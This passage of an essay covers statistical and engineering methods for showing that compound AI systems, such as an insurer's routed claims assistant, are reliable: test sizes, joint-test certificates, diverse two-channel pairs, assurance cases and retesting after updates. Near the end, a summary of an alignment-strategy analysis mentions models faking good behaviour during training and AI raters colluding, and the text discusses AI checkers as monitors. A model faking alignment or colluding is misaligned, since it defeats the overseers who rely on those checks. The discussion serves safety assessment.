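A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests. The test cases must also occur as often as they do in real use, and someone has to know the right answers. If the clerks who work out the answers make one mistake in 1,000 claims, a perfect assistant will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests.

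Flight control has far stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. On average, one computer would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 computers running at once would take 114 years to produce a single failure.

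Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Combining several versions doesn't avoid the problem, because no experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

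A long run of successes is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, repeat an argument that Littlewood and Strigini made in 1993: n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n. For separate requests, suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n successes, the probability that the next m requests all succeed is

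(n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

which is about one half when m = n.

To expect more than this, the assessor needs some reason besides the test to think that the system has no faults. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of that beforehand and has no idea how often the system would fail if it did have one. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would pass n tests. After n successes, the probability of n more is

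(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x),

which is at least 97%, whatever the value of x. An assessor might reach 90% confidence in a short program by proving that it is correct. Nobody can reasonably be that sure that a language model has no faults, but a compound system can contain short programs as well as models.

### A guarantee from partial joint tests

Sometimes a company has tested the parts of its system in overlapping groups but never all together. For such cases, Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a certificate, which is a minimum reliability for the whole system that holds with a stated confidence. They count how often each part succeeds and how often groups of parts succeed on the same requests, then calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those counts.

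Suppose a system has three parts, A, B and C. Each succeeds on 60% of requests, and any two both succeed on 46.5%. Then A succeeds while B fails on 60% − 46.5% = 13.5% of requests, and A succeeds while C fails on 13.5%. In the worst case, these are different requests, so all three parts succeed on at least 60% − 13.5% − 13.5% = 33%. The individual success rates alone would not guarantee that all three ever succeed together, because three 40% failure rates add up to 120% and could cover every request.

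For more parts, a computer has to search through every possible pattern of success and failure. Four parts have 16 patterns, but fifty have more than a quadrillion, so the method works only for small systems.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried it on 717 missions that four copies of one model had each attempted separately. The table shows what can be inferred from different counts from these missions about how often all four succeed. The last figure is a standard confidence limit, added for comparison.

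| Counts used | Minimum, ignoring sampling error | Minimum with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single copies and pairs | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| Single copies, pairs and groups of three | 52.7% | 41.2% |
| All four together | 53.3% | about 50% |

Adding the groups of three raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41% without any new missions. But directly counting how often all four succeeded is much simpler and does better than either certificate. A company should therefore run its whole system if it can, and use the certificate only if it can't.

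Filling the gap with a model of how failures are correlated can overstate the system's reliability. A common model assumes that a single hidden factor affects all the parts. In the three-part example, it gives a reliability of 39.2%, although the true figure could be as low as 33.0%. If the true figure is 33.0%, more data make the estimate more misleading, because the margin of error around 39.2% shrinks until the range no longer includes 33.0%.

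Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated systems that violated the fitted model's assumption about a single factor. With 250 missions, the model's lower limit was at or below the true reliability in 36% of simulations, when it should have been in 95%. With 2,000 missions, this dropped to 1%. When the assumption was correct, it was 94% to 96%. They deliberately chose the worst case, so the simulations don't show how often real systems violate the assumption this badly. But the single and pairwise success rates were the same whether or not the assumption was correct, so a company that had only those rates couldn't tell whether to trust the lower limit.

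The same researchers also address the common bad habit of watching a dashboard and stopping the test when the number looks good, which ordinary confidence limits don't allow for. Their alternative is a score that starts at 1. To show that reliability is above 80%, for example, each success can multiply the score by 1.125 and each failure can halve it. If reliability is exactly 80%, the score doesn't rise on average, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A team can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes 26 successes if there are no failures.

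A score of 20 remains evidence of the system's past performance even if the system later gets worse. In one check of the researchers' software, the certificate correctly stayed in force through 340 failures in a row. The certificate therefore can't replace monitoring.

### Pairing a complex part with a simple one

Two complex parts can fail on the same difficult inputs, so the chance that both fail isn't simply the product of their failure rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to assess the reliability of the pair when one part is so simple that it may have no faults. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its failure rate had to be no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired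 and does much less.

Let a be the probability that the complex part fails on a given demand, and b the probability that the simple part has any dangerous fault. If the simple part has none, the pair never fails. If it has one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex part does. Whether the simple part has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a demand that defeats the complex part says nothing about it. The probabilities therefore multiply:

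P(both fail) ≤ a × b.

Both parts may still rest on the same mistaken requirement. To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that such a shared error exists, and assume that the pair would then always fail. The limit becomes C + a × b. They suggest 1 in 100,000 is a plausible value of C for a carefully engineered safety system. With that value, if a is 1 in 1,000 and b is 1 in 100, the limit is 2 in 100,000. Supporting that claim by testing alone would take about 150,000 demands without a failure.

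The result partly expresses the assessor's belief. Leaving C aside, the assessor is 99% sure that the pair will never fail and sees a 1% chance that it will fail as often as the complex part does. If anyone finds a dangerous fault in the simple part, the assessor can no longer hold that belief. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the simple part completely, not just repair the fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, to "quasi-perfect" parts, which may fail extremely rarely.

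The insurer could apply this argument to its payment calculation. A short program recalculates each payment, and a clerk takes over if the result differs from the specialist's. Suppose the specialist miscalculates 1% of payments and the insurer is 95% sure that the program is correct. The chance of an undetected wrong payment is then at most 1% × 5% = 0.05%. But if the insurer also thinks there is a 1% chance that the written rules omit something, as with the forgotten limit on hotel costs, that maximum rises to 1.05%. Proofreading the rules would then lower it far more than testing the program further.

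The argument covers only errors that the simple part can detect. No short program can decide whether a customer's story fits a clause, and a second language model is too complex to plausibly be perfect.

### Connecting the evidence

Different methods will therefore support different parts of a claim about the assistant, and someone has to show that the parts together support the whole claim. Engineers do this with an assurance case, which *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes as a set of claims about a system, justified by an argument based on evidence. The paper recommends making each step of the argument deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true.

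This demanding rule helps to expose gaps. Suppose the insurer claims that at most 1 letter in 200 states the wrong payment, and offers the specialists' test results as evidence. The claim doesn't follow from those results, because even if every specialist worked correctly, the connecting software could have changed an amount or the policy document could have been out of date. The insurer also needs to claim that amounts reach the next step unchanged and that the policy document is current, and to give evidence for each. An automatic comparison could support the claim about amounts, and an employee's signed check could support the claim about the policy document.

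*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) advises engineers to assume that the AI parts of a system will sometimes fail and to check them from outside. It recommends that companies and regulators assess the deployed system, because the possible harms depend on what people use it for. Conventional software can do some of the checking, but other tasks need AI checkers, which the paper says should be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

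Requiring the checker to be more reliable than the specialist seems too strict. A checker that is wrong as often as the specialist can still catch most of the specialist's errors if the two make different mistakes, although it will raise more false alarms. Diversity is harder to do without, and Bloomfield and Rushby's longer 2024 report also discusses its limits. The report considers using a detector to choose among guards specialized for different situations. Such a detector is a router, so an assurance case has to allow for its mistakes too.

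The methods that AI companies use to make models behave safely can also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) assesses seven such methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. These three share five weaknesses. For example, all might fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behavior, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing one. The two that rely on other AI systems might also fail if those systems colluded.

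Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that was faking. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge answers. But both could fail if a model generalized from its training to new situations in a dangerous way, a weakness Dung and Mai found in six of the seven methods.

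The authors call their judgments exploratory, and they measured no failure rates. Two methods can share five possible weaknesses and still rarely fail together, if the conditions that expose those weaknesses are rare. The analysis is nevertheless a useful warning for compound systems, because specialists from different companies may have gone through the same kind of safety training. An assurance case shouldn't count their refusals as independent safeguards without testing whether they are.

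### A routed system compared with one model

Suppose the insurer has to choose between a set of routed specialists and one stronger model. The router sends 2% of claims to the wrong specialist. Specialists fail on 1% of claims in their own area and 20% of others, so the routed system gets

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%

of claims wrong before checking. The stronger model gets only 0.8% wrong. But the routed system has a checker from another model family that catches 70% of errors, while the stronger model has a related checker that catches 40%. The routed system then fails silently on 0.41% of claims and the stronger model on 0.48%.

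| System | Wrong before checking | Silent failures if the checker catches 70% | Silent failures if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed specialists | 1.38% | 0.41% | 0.83% |
| One stronger model | 0.80% | 0.24% | 0.48% |

If the two systems swap checkers, the ranking reverses. The routed system's advantage came entirely from its checker, and the insurer could usually give the stronger model an equally good one. That combination would have fewer silent failures than any other in the table.

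The 0.41% figure for the routed system also depends on the checker catching errors on misrouted claims as often as other errors, which may be too optimistic. If a pet claim goes to the travel specialist and the checker also receives the travel policy, it may approve the wrong answer. Misrouted claims account for 0.4 percentage points of the 1.38% error rate before checking. If the checker catches none of these errors, silent failures rise to 0.98% × 0.3 + 0.4% = 0.69%, which is worse than even the stronger model with the poor checker. The routed system does better than that model only if the checker catches at least 54% of errors on misrouted claims.

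It would be impractical for the insurer to compare the two systems by running both and counting errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 0.41% and 0.48%, it would need about 160,000 claims with known answers for each system. Measuring the checkers is much easier, because about 40 known errors for each would give the same chance of distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 40% one. These errors should come from the system the checker will monitor, and some should be from misrouted claims.

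### What to retest after a change

All these results describe one version of the system. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their certificate no longer applies after a model upgrade, a change in the mix of tasks or a new arrangement of the parts. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise warn that updates can undermine evidence from earlier use. But the insurer doesn't have to discard all its evidence whenever it replaces a part.

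| Change | What still holds | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a specialist | The failure rates of parts whose inputs stay the same | Its failure rate, the later steps that use its output, and how many of its errors the checker catches |
| New router | Each specialist's failure rate on each kind of claim | How often claims go to the wrong specialist, and whether the checker notices |
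| New checker | The failure rate before checking | Catch rates for every specialist, and false alarms |
| Edited payment program | The payment specialist's failure rate | The whole argument that the program has no faults |
| New mix of claims | Failure rates on each familiar kind of claim | The share of each kind, and failure rates on any new kind |

Replacing a specialist can also cause a nearest-neighbor router to misroute claims, because its record of right answers comes from the old version. If the new specialist is better at some claims and worse at others, the router will keep routing claims by the old pattern until someone updates the record.

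Joint results become outdated faster than results for single parts. The larger of Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificates uses 14 counts for four copies of a model: four for single copies, six for pairs and four for groups of three. Replacing one copy leaves only three single counts, three pair counts and one group-of-three count valid, so half the counts have to be repeated. This assumes the copies work separately. In a chain, replacing the first part changes the input of all the others, so even more counts may have to be repeated.

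The insurer can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same claims. If the new version gives a wrong answer, either the old version gave the same wrong answer or the two versions differed. The new failure rate is therefore at most

old failure rate + share of claims on which the new version differs and is wrong.

Suppose an earlier test showed that the old version fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims. The insurer now runs both versions on 30,000 claims, and they differ on 2% of them. A clerk needs to check only those 600 claims. If the new version is right on all of them, its failure rate is below about 2 in 10,000. This limit is the sum of two limits that each have 95% confidence, so its own confidence is at least 90%. The old result must also still apply to the claims that customers now send. Each further update that the insurer tests this way adds another 1 in 10,000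 to the limit and lowers the confidence again, so the insurer eventually has to repeat the full test.
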